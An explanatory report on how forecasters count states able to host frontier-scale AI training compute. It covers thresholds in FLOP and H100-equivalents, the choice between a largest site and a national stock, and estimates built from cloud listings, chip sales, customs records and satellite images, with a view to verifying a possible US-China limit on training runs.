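# Forecasting how many states will host frontier-scale AI training compute

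## What the forecasts count and why the number matters

Developers train the most advanced AI systems on very large numbers of specialised processors in data centres. Forecasters of AI computing power try to estimate how many states (countries, not US states) have enough of these processors on their territory to train a frontier model, meaning one comparable to the most capable of its time, and how many will have enough by a later date such as 2030.

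The estimate helps show how well an agreement between the United States and China, with each checking the other's compliance, could limit large training runs. That depends on how much computing power capable of such runs lies in other states, now and in 2030. If there were very little, the two governments could together monitor almost all the relevant computing power. If there were a lot, spread over a dozen countries, large training runs could continue elsewhere even if both governments kept to the agreement.

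No such agreement exists. The idea drew more official attention during 2026, but none of the steps described here limits the size of a training run. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that on 28 July leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Amodo, the hardware firm that published it, builds such tools and so has an interest in the matter. In September Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington, and their governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, though Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes plans for a dialogue in Shenzhen on "superintelligence", in which the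 two sides would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents. In November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side explained how this would work.

### Chips, training runs and sites

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known families. An AI model consists largely of adjustable numbers called weights, and a big model has hundreds of billions or trillions of them. During a training run, thousands of chips process a huge amount of data over weeks or months, repeatedly comparing the model's output with the data and adjusting the weights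 slightly to improve the next output.

Forecasters measure the total work of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. That cap is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took roughly four times as much. The H100, a chip that Nvidia launched in 2023, can perform at most about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second. Running nonstop at that speed, one H100 would take about sixteen years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and 6,000 of them would take about a day. Real runs fall well short of peak speed, so they would take longer.

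Companies also use AI chips to run finished models, which the industry calls inference. Inference, such as answering chatbot users, divides into many small jobs, and a modest group of chips can handle each one with little more than text going in and out. Training a large model is a single job, and the chips working on it must keep exchanging updates to the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to use this difference to permit inference while blocking the training of large models. Engineers could give a group of, say, 128 chips fast links to one another and an outside connection that is fast enough for text but too slow for training updates.

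Training and inference also tend to happen in different places. A voice assistant feels slow if the server is on another continent, so companies have a reason to put inference chips near their users, but a developer can usually send a training job abroad without losing much performance. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, reports this from interviews with experts. It fits the paper's October 2023 survey of six large providers' cloud data centres, which found that older chips, adequate for inference, were spread more evenly around the world than the newer chips that suit training. A state can therefore host a fair number of AI chips without being close to able to train a frontier model.

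A forecaster also has to say whether the count rests on a state's largest site or on its national stock. A site is one or more neighbouring data centre buildings with a common owner or operator. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the largest sites, sets no fixed limit on the distance between buildings but uses less than ten kilometres as a rule of thumb. The national stock is all the AI chips in a state. A state with one huge site and a state with forty small ones may have the same stock, but only the first can easily use all of it to train one model. That advantage may not last. Scher and Thiergart warn that many small or medium collections of chips, of perhaps 5,000 each, could together carry out a large training run, especially if someone were trying to hide it.

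Chips differ in speed, so forecasters convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100 chips with the same combined peak speed. If a newer chip is two and a half times as fast as an H100, then 1,000 of the newer chips count as 2,500 H100e. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides each chip's maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second. Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use this low-precision format. The unit is convenient but somewhat crude, because it leaves out memory and the links between chips. Lehdonvirta and colleagues also point out that hardware that does very well at one kind of task may do much worse at another.

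Outsiders often don't know how many chips a site holds, but they can see evidence of its electricity use, such as cooling equipment on a roof or the capacity stated in a permit. Many estimates therefore start from IT power, the electrical capacity that serves the computers and their network and storage equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power might need 140 megawatts in all. Treating the total as IT power would inflate the estimate of its chips by 40%, and press announcements frequently give a figure in megawatts without specifying which it is.

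### Hosts, operators, suppliers and users

A state can have four relations to the same chips. It may host them on its territory. Its companies may own the chips or operate the data centre. Its companies may supply the hardware, which includes designing the chips, manufacturing them and building the machines that manufacture them. Or its developers may use the chips, often by renting them.

At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, separating these relations matters little because the host state and the companies involved are all American. Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user, and it estimates that the newest chips are Nvidia's. But a US cloud company might also operate a data centre in Malaysia with Nvidia chips and rent it to a Chinese developer. Malaysia would then be the host, the United States the home of the operator and supplier, and China the home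 of the user. All three governments could plausibly claim some say over how the data centre is used, and a table of "AI compute by country" could list it under any of them.

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu ask how much AI compute is on each country's territory, who owns the data centres there by nationality, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. The answers can differ widely. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States and found that US companies operate almost half of them by investment value. The estimate is rough because the data end in 2024, investment is used as a proxy for computing capacity, and the researchers could not identify an operator for projects worth more than a third of the total. Still,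 it shows that having a data centre on its territory does not by itself give a government control of it.

The forecasts count host states. International law gives a state jurisdiction over what happens on its territory, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues call this the most enforceable form of jurisdiction, one that small states have as well as large ones. Hosting also matters because an inspector needs the host's consent to enter a building and count chips. A state may also claim authority over its own companies abroad under the nationality principle, and both the United States and China have laws that require their companies to hand over data wherever it is stored. But Richardson and colleagues caution that a legal claim does not by itself give a state control, which also depends on the company's cooperation, the government's power to enforce the claim, and what other governments with claims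 of their own will accept.

A count of host states does not distinguish between a US-operated site in the Gulf and a locally operated one of the same size, although Washington could influence the first far more easily. Anyone who uses the count to judge an agreement also needs to know who operates each site.

### What two states could check

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement. The state being examined is the "Prover" and the state examining it is the "Verifier". In a bilateral agreement on training runs, the United States and China would each take both roles, without an international inspectorate between them. Satellites and intelligence services can find large buildings and power supplies without the other state's permission, but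 they cannot reliably reveal what the chips inside are computing, so the two states would also have to cooperate.

Scher and Thiergart describe the cooperative part in two steps. The Verifier first establishes where the Prover's chips are, for example by sending inspectors to count them and install cameras, and by following new chips from the factory. It then checks that nobody is using the known chips for a forbidden run. One method, similar to an audit, is to account for the hours the chips were available. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month. If the Verifier can confirm what the chips were doing for all but 100,000 of those hours, the unexplained hours allow only about 7 × 10^23 FLOP even at peak speed, which is too little for a run of 10^24. This rules out such a run only if the Prover cannot add unexplained hours from later months or other sites,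 which is why the first step has to find nearly all the chips.

Much of this has not been built yet. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the technical methods needed years of development, although physical access could often substitute for them. Harack and colleagues thought that rules on data centre computations could not be verified at the time, but could be within a few years of serious effort. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) still say that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing.

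Additional host states would strain the arrangement even if the technology worked perfectly. Neither step of the procedure would cover chips in a third state, because a two-state agreement gives Washington and Beijing no right to count them, and all their hours would go unexplained. Harack and colleagues note that an agreement short of global membership may have to allow for the capabilities of states that have not joined. A developer barred from a large run at home might also try to rent the capacity abroad. Bringing the third state in would extend the agreement to its chips but change the agreement's character, since the number of pairs of states that must satisfy one another grows faster than the number of members. Harack and colleagues find international institutions particularly valuable once three or more states have to follow complicated procedures together. Scher and Thiergart similarly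 observe that concentrating AI chips in few places reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, they estimate that the next closest actor would catch up, likely within a couple of years. They advocate a worldwide halt, and their estimates are based on the state of the field in late 2025. They expect that the United States and China, acting together, could persuade or pressure nearly all other states to join. How hard that would be depends a good deal on how many of those states have a frontier-scale site to give up.

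### Two expectations about 2030

Some expect the capacity to stay where it is. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* stresses that a frontier developer needs billions of dollars, advanced chips and very large data centres, and describes these capabilities as overwhelmingly concentrated in the United States and China. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest why this could last. The first large group of companies training big models arose in the United States, so cloud providers put their most powerful chips there. Large clusters are cheaper to run when many customers share them, and developers elsewhere could send their training jobs to America, so demand from other countries fed the existing centres instead of creating new ones. Many industries have stayed where they started for similar reasons. National programmes might not change the pattern much, because many have been small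 compared with the cloud companies' investments or have relied on those companies' infrastructure.

The opposing view is that capacity will spread, and that it was concentrated early on mostly because new chips go first to the market where Nvidia has its strongest distribution and reach other countries later, as most technologies do. More suppliers, including Huawei, are entering the field. Governments also have motives that have little to do with cost. CSET's *Securing the Future of Trusted Semiconductor Supply Chains*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes countries as racing to set up domestic computing infrastructure for economic growth, security and independence. Some developers have data that they are not allowed to send abroad, which gives them a reason to train locally even at a higher price. By a lenient standard, more than two countries already have the capacity,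 since ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a study that found cloud infrastructure suitable for training AI in 24 countries.

"Suitable for training AI" is a much lower standard than "sufficient to train a frontier model", and much of the disagreement between forecasts comes from differences like this. Forecasts that compute will spread and forecasts that it will stay concentrated can both be right. As chips get faster and cheaper, more states will be able to complete a training run of any fixed size, while the United States and China may still hold most of the world's capacity and all of its largest sites.

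## Choosing the threshold at which a state counts

Whether a state counts as frontier-scale depends on three choices. A forecaster can set a fixed threshold or one that moves with the leader, can apply it to a state's largest site or to its total national capacity, and can measure capacity in chips or electrical power.

An absolute threshold is a fixed requirement, such as completing a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. A relative threshold is a share of what the leader has, such as 10% of the capacity of the world's largest site. The two can give very different counts of states, and the difference grows over time.

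### A fixed training run

Regulators already use absolute thresholds for AI models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, give two examples. The EU's AI Act puts extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule from the last days of the Biden administration, drew its line at 10^26. To turn such a figure into a test for states, a forecaster adds a deadline and works out how many chips could finish the run in time:

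training time = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved)

The formula includes the share of peak because chips spend part of a run waiting for data or for one another. One H100e has a peak speed of 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP per second. If a developer achieves 40% of that, each H100e performs about 7.9 × 10^14 operations per second, or 6.2 × 10^21 over 90 days (7.776 million seconds). Dividing 10^26 by 6.2 × 10^21 gives about 16,000 H100e.

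The 40% is an assumption, and the number of chips required depends on it. At 30%, the run needs almost 22,000 H100e. At 40%, the requirement doubles to about 32,000 if the developer trains in a 16-bit format, which an H100 processes at half the speed. A developer willing to wait a whole year needs only 4,000. A state with an estimated 14,000 or 20,000 H100e is therefore too close to the threshold to classify with much confidence.

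An absolute threshold suits an agreement that caps training runs at a fixed size, because such an agreement needs to know whether someone outside it could exceed the cap. It also lets forecasters compare counts from different years. But the count depends heavily on where the threshold is set. At the cap of 10^24 FLOP that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose, the same formula gives a threshold of about 160 H100e. Twenty standard servers hold that many chips, and very few industrialised states would fall below it.

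A fixed threshold stops describing the frontier over time. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI similarly concluded from its own projections that regulators who rely on training compute will have to either cope with a large number of qualifying models or keep raising the threshold. A forecaster who keeps the threshold at 10^26 and still calls the result "frontier-scale" will eventually count states that are far behind the leaders.

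### A share of the largest site

A relative threshold avoids this problem. Because hardware improves so quickly, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) included in its data set only systems with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Tennessee, as the world's largest in November 2026. If Colossus 2 has 1.475 million H100e, a threshold of 10% of its size is 147,500 H100e, and a threshold of 1% is 14,750. That size is high among the available estimates. In June Epoch AI projected 1.1 million for July 2026, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put SpaceXAI's expansion target at around 1.4 million. With 1.1 million, the 10% threshold would be 110,000. A state whose largest site has 120,000 H100e would meet that threshold but not the higher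 one, so a revised estimate of Colossus 2's size could change whether the state counts.

The threshold rises because the world's largest site keeps growing. The largest had about 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and about 760,000 in late May 2026. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it has slightly more than tripled each year. By its count, the record for IT power has doubled only every ten months, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Pilz and colleagues found that the computing performance of leading systems doubled every nine months between 2019 and early 2025. Growth therefore seems to have sped up, although they measured 16-bit performance and fitted their trend to the ten largest systems rather than to the record alone.

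A site can grow fast and still fall below a threshold that rises this quickly. Oracle's data centre at Batam, in Indonesia, had 40,000 H100e in May 2025, a fifth of the record at the time. By April 2026 it had 84,000, but the record had risen to 690,000, so Batam's share fell to 12%. Measured against Colossus 2 at 1.475 million, its share is less than 6%. Indonesia would have passed a 10% test in 2025 but would fail it now with twice the computing power, unless Batam or another Indonesian site has expanded a good deal since April.

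A site can grow as fast as the world market and still shrink as a share of the record. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A site that grew at that rate from 12% of the record would have about 9% a year later if the record kept growing as it has. A forecaster worried about this can instead set the threshold as a share of the world's total stock, which depends less on what one company builds.

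The percentages are easier to interpret as delays. If the record doubles every seven months, a site with 10% of the record is as large as the record site was about two years earlier, and a site with 1% is as large as the record site was roughly four years earlier. The trend may not last. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100e for that site in the last quarter of 2028. That would raise the 10% threshold to at least 510,000 H100e, but the site's projected capacity is only about a third of what two more years of seven-month doublings from Colossus 2 would produce.

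A relative threshold suits questions about competition, such as which states could host a rival to the leading developers. Its typical error is to leave out states that could train a model worth worrying about. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI, so it falls below a 10% threshold. But it has several times the 16,000 H100e needed to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days.

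### Why a fixed requirement becomes easier to meet

One reason is that chips are getting faster. Pilz and colleagues found that performance per chip in the leading systems rose about 1.6-fold a year. With chips two and a half times as fast as an H100, a state now needs only 6,500 of them to reach 16,000 H100e, and it can do this by replacing old chips without constructing a new building.

Algorithms matter at least as much. Better algorithms let a developer train a more capable model with the same amount of computation, or an equally capable one with less, though they don't reduce the number of chips needed for 10^26 FLOP. Their effect is hard to measure because AI models soon reach the top score on most tests, which makes models from different years difficult to compare. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by fitting 1,324 scores, from 179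 models on 38 tests, to one common scale. It gives each model a capability rating and each test a difficulty rating, and uses the gap between them to predict the score. From this scale, the paper estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

If that holds, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train this year will take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. The hardware needed for a 90-day run will fall from 16,000 H100e to about 2,700 and then to 450. A fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would then be far too high for forecasting which states can train a model as capable as today's.

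Anthropic's recent disclosure suggests that 10^26 FLOP may already be too high for that purpose. In December, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published figures showing that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that some of these models set new performance records, and that Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits rapid algorithmic progress. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 alone can miss capable models, and the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June. About 1,600 H100e could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in 90 days.

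"Most" allows for exceptions, which may be the most important models. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more without contradicting the statement, and guesses 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0. Such a run would need about 49,000 H100e for 90 days, or twice as many in the 16-bit format the commenter has in mind. This is an outsider's guess, but it is a reason to keep a threshold above 10^26 FLOP in the set.

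The figures also depend on which stages of training they include. Training starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and continues with post-training, which teaches it to reason, write code and follow instructions. Epoch AI notes that pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now use much more compute for post-training and for generating artificial training data, and regulatory totals often leave some of this out. Anthropic's figure includes post-training, according to backslashN. A forecaster should count all stages of training, since they all need chips.

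Followers may not get the full benefit of the sixfold gain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, the same technique makes a 10^20 FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient and a 10^25 FLOP run four times as efficient. A state with few chips would therefore gain less than the average. Its developers also have to learn of the improvements, many of which companies keep secret.

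### Compute beyond a single run

A developer also needs chips for experiments before a big run and for serving users afterwards. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e for research, training and inference at the end of 2025, roughly a hundred times what a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP requires. It estimates over a million for Anthropic and 600,000 to 700,000 for xAI (now part of SpaceX). These totals are more tentative than Epoch AI's usual figures, but Anthropic's spending also suggests that it uses a large number of chips. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

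Finding the efficient recipe probably took far more computation than using it once, so the low totals for individual Claude models do not mean that a state with 16,000 H100e could support the next Anthropic. Such a state is better placed to repeat a leaked or published recipe. The right threshold depends on the purpose of the count. Someone forecasting which states will have leading AI industries should set it at hundreds of thousands of H100e or more. The lower threshold is right for an agreement meant to prevent certain models from existing, because a single run can defeat the agreement.

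### One site or the national stock

Either kind of threshold can apply to a state's largest site or to all the chips on its territory. Pilz and colleagues counted only systems on a single campus, where one operator can easily use all the chips to train one model. This method can miss a state whose capacity is spread out. Counting all the chips in a state can make it look capable of a training run that nobody there could organise, because the total includes chips that belong to rival companies, chips that are busy serving users, and small installations with poor connections.

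The choice of threshold depends on how well developers can train one model across several sites. In ordinary training, the chips combine their updates after every step, before the next one begins. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each update takes two bytes per weight, and a step lasts ten seconds. A site that sends its full update to another at every step needs a connection of about 1.6 terabits per second. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023, needs much less. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps, then the sites average their changes and continue from the result. If they do this every 500 steps, a connection of about 3.2 gigabits per second is enough, and a company can rent one.

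The start-up Prime Intellect used a version of this method in 2024 to train a model with ten billion weights on machines spread over three continents. The run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26, so we can't tell from it whether infrequent exchanges would work as well for a frontier model. Large companies have instead built very fast links between their own sites, which is more expensive. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023. Microsoft has connected its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin so they can work on the same job. Epoch AI estimates that the two sites together had about 820,000 H100e in April 2026, more than the largest single site at the time.

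Companies have a growing motive to split training runs across several sites. Pilz and colleagues calculated that a leading system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts if past trends continued, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. They expected power shortages to push developers towards splitting runs in this way. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* likewise raises the possibility of frontier models being trained at distant sites, because it is hard to deliver so much power to one place.

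The evidence that a training run can be split across sites is good for a few large, very well-connected sites with one operator, and much weaker for dozens of small ones. The national stock is therefore the better unit where one company or the government controls most of a state's chips, or could take control of them, and each site is big enough to hold a copy of the model. It is also the safer unit for judging an agreement, because someone hiding a run has a reason to accept some inefficiency. Four collections of 5,000 H100e, the size that Scher and Thiergart warned about, exceed the 16,000 needed for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Where many companies own a state's chips and mostly use them to serve customers, the largest site is the more realistic unit.

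Neither unit covers a training run split between states. An operator with 8,000 H100e in each of two neighbouring states could in principle complete the run, although neither state would pass the test alone.

### Chips or power

Counting in H100e fits the formula best, but many estimates start from IT power. 16,000 H100s would draw about 23 megawatts of IT power. They fill 2,000 standard servers, each drawing up to about 10.2 kilowatts, and Epoch AI adds 14% for networking, storage and other equipment in the building.

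With a threshold in megawatts, forecasters would not have to convert power into chips, but Epoch AI expects its estimate of a site's IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time. The larger problem is that megawatts do not distinguish new chips from old. The record for computing capacity more than triples each year while the record for power grows about 2.3-fold, so each megawatt at the largest site delivers roughly 1.4 times as much computing as a year before. A fixed power threshold therefore overrates a state with older or less efficient chips, and forecasters would have to lower it every year to keep it equivalent to the same training run.

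H100e is a less reliable guide to inference capacity than to training capacity. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. For a single training run, H100e is still the best common unit. Power is most useful as a check on it, or as a substitute when nobody knows which chips a site has.

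### A set of thresholds

No single threshold answers every question, so forecasters should count at several and see which states appear only at the lower ones. Each threshold can apply to a state's largest site or to its national stock, and a count should specify which, along with the threshold. The requirements in the table assume 8-bit training at 40% of peak speed. They also assume that Colossus 2 has 1.475 million H100e in late 2026 and that the largest site has 5.1 million in late 2028. At present, 1% of the largest site and 10^26 FLOP in 90 days require almost the same number of chips, but by late 2028 the 1% threshold would require three times as many as the other.

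| Threshold | H100e needed, late 2026 | H100e needed, late 2028 | What passing it indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP in 90 days | 160 | 160 | Could reach the strict cap in Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement |
| 10^25 FLOP in 90 days | 1,600 | 1,600 | Could train a model at the EU's threshold, which Anthropic also recommends |
| 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 16,000 | 16,000 | Could complete a larger run than most 2026 Claude models needed |
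| 10^27 FLOP in 90 days | 160,000 | 160,000 | Could complete a run several times larger than the outside guess for Claude Fable 5.0 |
| 1% of the largest site | 14,750 | 51,000 | Roughly four years behind the largest site at recent growth rates |
| 10% of the largest site | 147,500 | 510,000 | Roughly two years behind the largest site at recent growth rates |

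## Estimating how much AI compute each state has

Chip companies don't consistently disclose how many chips they sell, and data centre operators often don't disclose what they have installed. Researchers therefore estimate compute from cloud companies' lists of machines for rent, news of individual clusters, sales and customs figures, and satellite images. Their estimates differ because all these records are incomplete and because some methods measure who owns the chips while others measure where the chips are.

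### Surveys of public cloud regions

Cloud companies group their data centres into regions and publish the types of machine customers can rent in each. A researcher can use these lists to identify which AI chips each region offers, then match the region to the state where it is located. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu found AI chips in 33 countries this way. Cloud companies offered chips suited to training in 24 of them, and only chips better suited to inference in the other nine.

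The method measures location directly, regardless of who owns the data centre, but it doesn't measure quantity. The lists show only what customers can rent, so a region with eight H100s looks the same as one with eighty thousand. The survey shows only that a state has at least one server, while reaching 16,000 H100e takes about 2,000 standard servers.

The survey also misses chips that outsiders cannot rent. Meta, one of the five American companies that own most of the world's AI chips, has no cloud division, according to Epoch AI. The survey can also miss chips that national laboratories and firms buy for their own use. Some of the 24 countries may therefore have far fewer than 16,000 H100e, while a country outside the group may have more. The survey is most useful for identifying which countries to investigate further.

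### Databases of known clusters

Researchers can estimate how much AI compute a country has by collecting reports of its individual clusters, multiplying the number of chips in each by their peak speed, and adding up the results. Pilz and colleagues did this for 500 systems. In April 2025 they reported that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in their data set and China 15%. Britain, Germany and Japan, which had long been prominent in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares.

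These are shares of the capacity in the data set, which the researchers estimated at 10–20% of the world total. They hold for the whole world only if clusters are about equally likely to be found in every country. If the data set included 20% of the capacity in the United States and most other countries but only 10% of China's, correcting for the difference would raise China's share from 15% to 26% and lower the American share to 65%.

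Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's cluster data up to July 2025 and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because coverage was limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters. Later estimates by other methods have still put China's share of computing performance below 15%. The data set also missed much American capacity, and China's share has fallen since. The 75% and 15% are best read as an early estimate, made when the largest known site had about a seventh of Colossus 2's current capacity.

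### Chip sales and the world's total stock

Counting chip sales avoids having to find every cluster. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips the main designers have delivered since 2022, using company earnings, analysts' estimates and media reports. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI allocates each company's reported revenue to chip models. It then divides the revenue for each model by an estimated price to get the number of chips, and converts those numbers into a total in H100e.

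Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026. Epoch AI's later *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) implies a higher total of about 20 million at the end of 2025, since it estimates that Google owned around 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the total.

That figure is nearly a year old, and the stock grows quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that sales of new capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023, much faster than they have since. If the 2.5-fold yearly growth in sales since 2024 continues through 2026 and the stock grows at the same rate, the total reached about 40 million H100e by the end of September and will be about 50 million at the end of the year.

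Shipments of Google's TPUs provide a rough check on this projection. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which produces the TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100e in its third financial quarter of 2026. The projection implies that the world added about 8 million H100e in the third calendar quarter, so TPUs would be about 25% of the compute added. They made up about 20% of the stock at the end of 2025, so the projection looks reasonable, though Broadcom's financial quarters don't match calendar quarters.

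The uncertainty is still large. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals extend about 1.5-fold in each direction, so an estimate of 40 million would have a range of about 27 to 60 million. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon, because it has to infer sales of Amazon's Trainium chips from indirect evidence. The total also includes chips that have reached a customer but are not yet running, and installation can take weeks or months. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, but this matters little because most of the stock was sold in the last two years.

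### Assigning the chips to owners

Epoch AI divides the world's total AI compute first by owner, using chip makers' disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. It credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so the compute OpenAI rents from Microsoft counts as Microsoft's.

By this method, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%. This figure covers chips bought through official channels, including Huawei's, but not smuggled chips or compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

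These shares are based on who owns the chips, and Epoch AI says its ownership data does not cover where the chips are located. American companies often build data centres abroad, but the United States also hosts chips belonging to many companies outside the top five, so its share as a host could be higher or lower than 71%.

The ownership data is even less informative about other states, because it groups smaller cloud companies, ordinary businesses and research laboratories into a remainder called "Other". One clue to where this compute is located is that sovereign compute programmes, which are government-backed projects to secure computing power for national purposes, made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. However, companies seem to own most of this hardware, so sovereign compute overlaps with the other ownership categories, and the 15% figure does not show which states have it.

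### Following the chips through customs

Customs records are better suited to locating chips, because they show goods crossing borders regardless of who owns them. In October 2026, Epoch AI published an explorer that combines global customs records with data on domestic production. According to the explorer, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the explorer, adds that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

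The method takes advantage of a bottleneck in the supply chain. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, meaning that they join the processor to its memory and mount both on a base. Most of the world's supply therefore has to pass through Taiwanese customs. In principle, an analyst can then estimate what stays in each state with a simple sum:

chips retained = imports + domestic production − exports

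Exports matter because chips often cross several borders before they are used. Taiwan may ship them to a factory in another country, which builds them into servers for a data centre elsewhere. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter* reports that Mexico supplied 34.5% of American server imports in the first half of 2026, just behind Taiwan's 36%. An analyst who counted the chips entering Mexico but not the servers leaving it would wrongly conclude that Mexico was one of the world's largest hosts of AI compute.

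The subtraction depends on accurate trade records, and two countries' records of the same trade can disagree. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. Using Malaysia's records instead of China's would assign about $3 billion of servers to Malaysia rather than China.

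Customs declarations also tend to give a shipment's value and broad product category, not the chip model, so converting dollars into H100e can introduce a large error. In figures from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a billion dollars buys 40,000 H100e if spent on H100s at $25,000 each. It bought about 65,000 in a shipment made up mostly of the newer B200, but only about 12,000 when China purchased the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules.

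Suppose a state keeps $300 million worth of servers after re-exports. A 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days needs 16,000 H100e. The state has about 12,000 H100e if the servers hold H100s, which is too few, but almost 20,000 if they hold mostly B200s, which is enough. Errors from misjudging the chip type partly average out for the United States because it has a huge number of shipments, but a small importer may have only a few large shipments, so its errors average out less.

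### Satellite images and permits

Estimates built up from individual sites avoid this problem, though they have others. Epoch AI's researchers find candidate sites through announcements, news and existing databases, then buy satellite images. They look for cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Permits can provide details the images don't show. American operators, for example, normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists how many there are and their capacity.

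Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so a site's cooling capacity is a good guide to its computing power. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. From the type of unit, the number and size of its fans and the area it takes up, the model predicts how much heat one unit can remove. The researchers then calculate:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

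The overhead is there because lights and power supplies give off heat too.

For one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, the model's estimate closely matches one based on a permit document. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, from which the model predicts 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

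To get from power to chips, the researchers divide again:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

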